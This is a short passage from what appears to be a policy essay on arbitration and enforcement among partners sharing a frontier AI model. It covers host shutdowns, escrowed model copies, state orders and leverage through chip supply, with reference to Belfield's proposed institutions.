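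Arbitration works best if the partners choose the arbitrator and the deadlines before a dispute begins. Their contract could require a first decision within 72 hours and oblige A to keep the power on and continue sending copies until then. Arbitration would also protect A, because the arbitrator could forbid the other partners to use an escrowed copy without A. But the arbitrator cannot physically keep the power on, and a court may need months to enforce the decision.

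Enforcement is even harder if the host is a state, or if the host's government orders the shutdown. A private host under such an order could truthfully say that it had no choice, and the contract might excuse it. The other partners would have to rely on their own leverage. Belfield treats access to advanced chips as the main incentive for states to join his proposed institutions, so partners that supplied the chips could refuse to send more. That threat would matter to a host that needed new hardware for the next run, but much less to one that had already copied the finished model.
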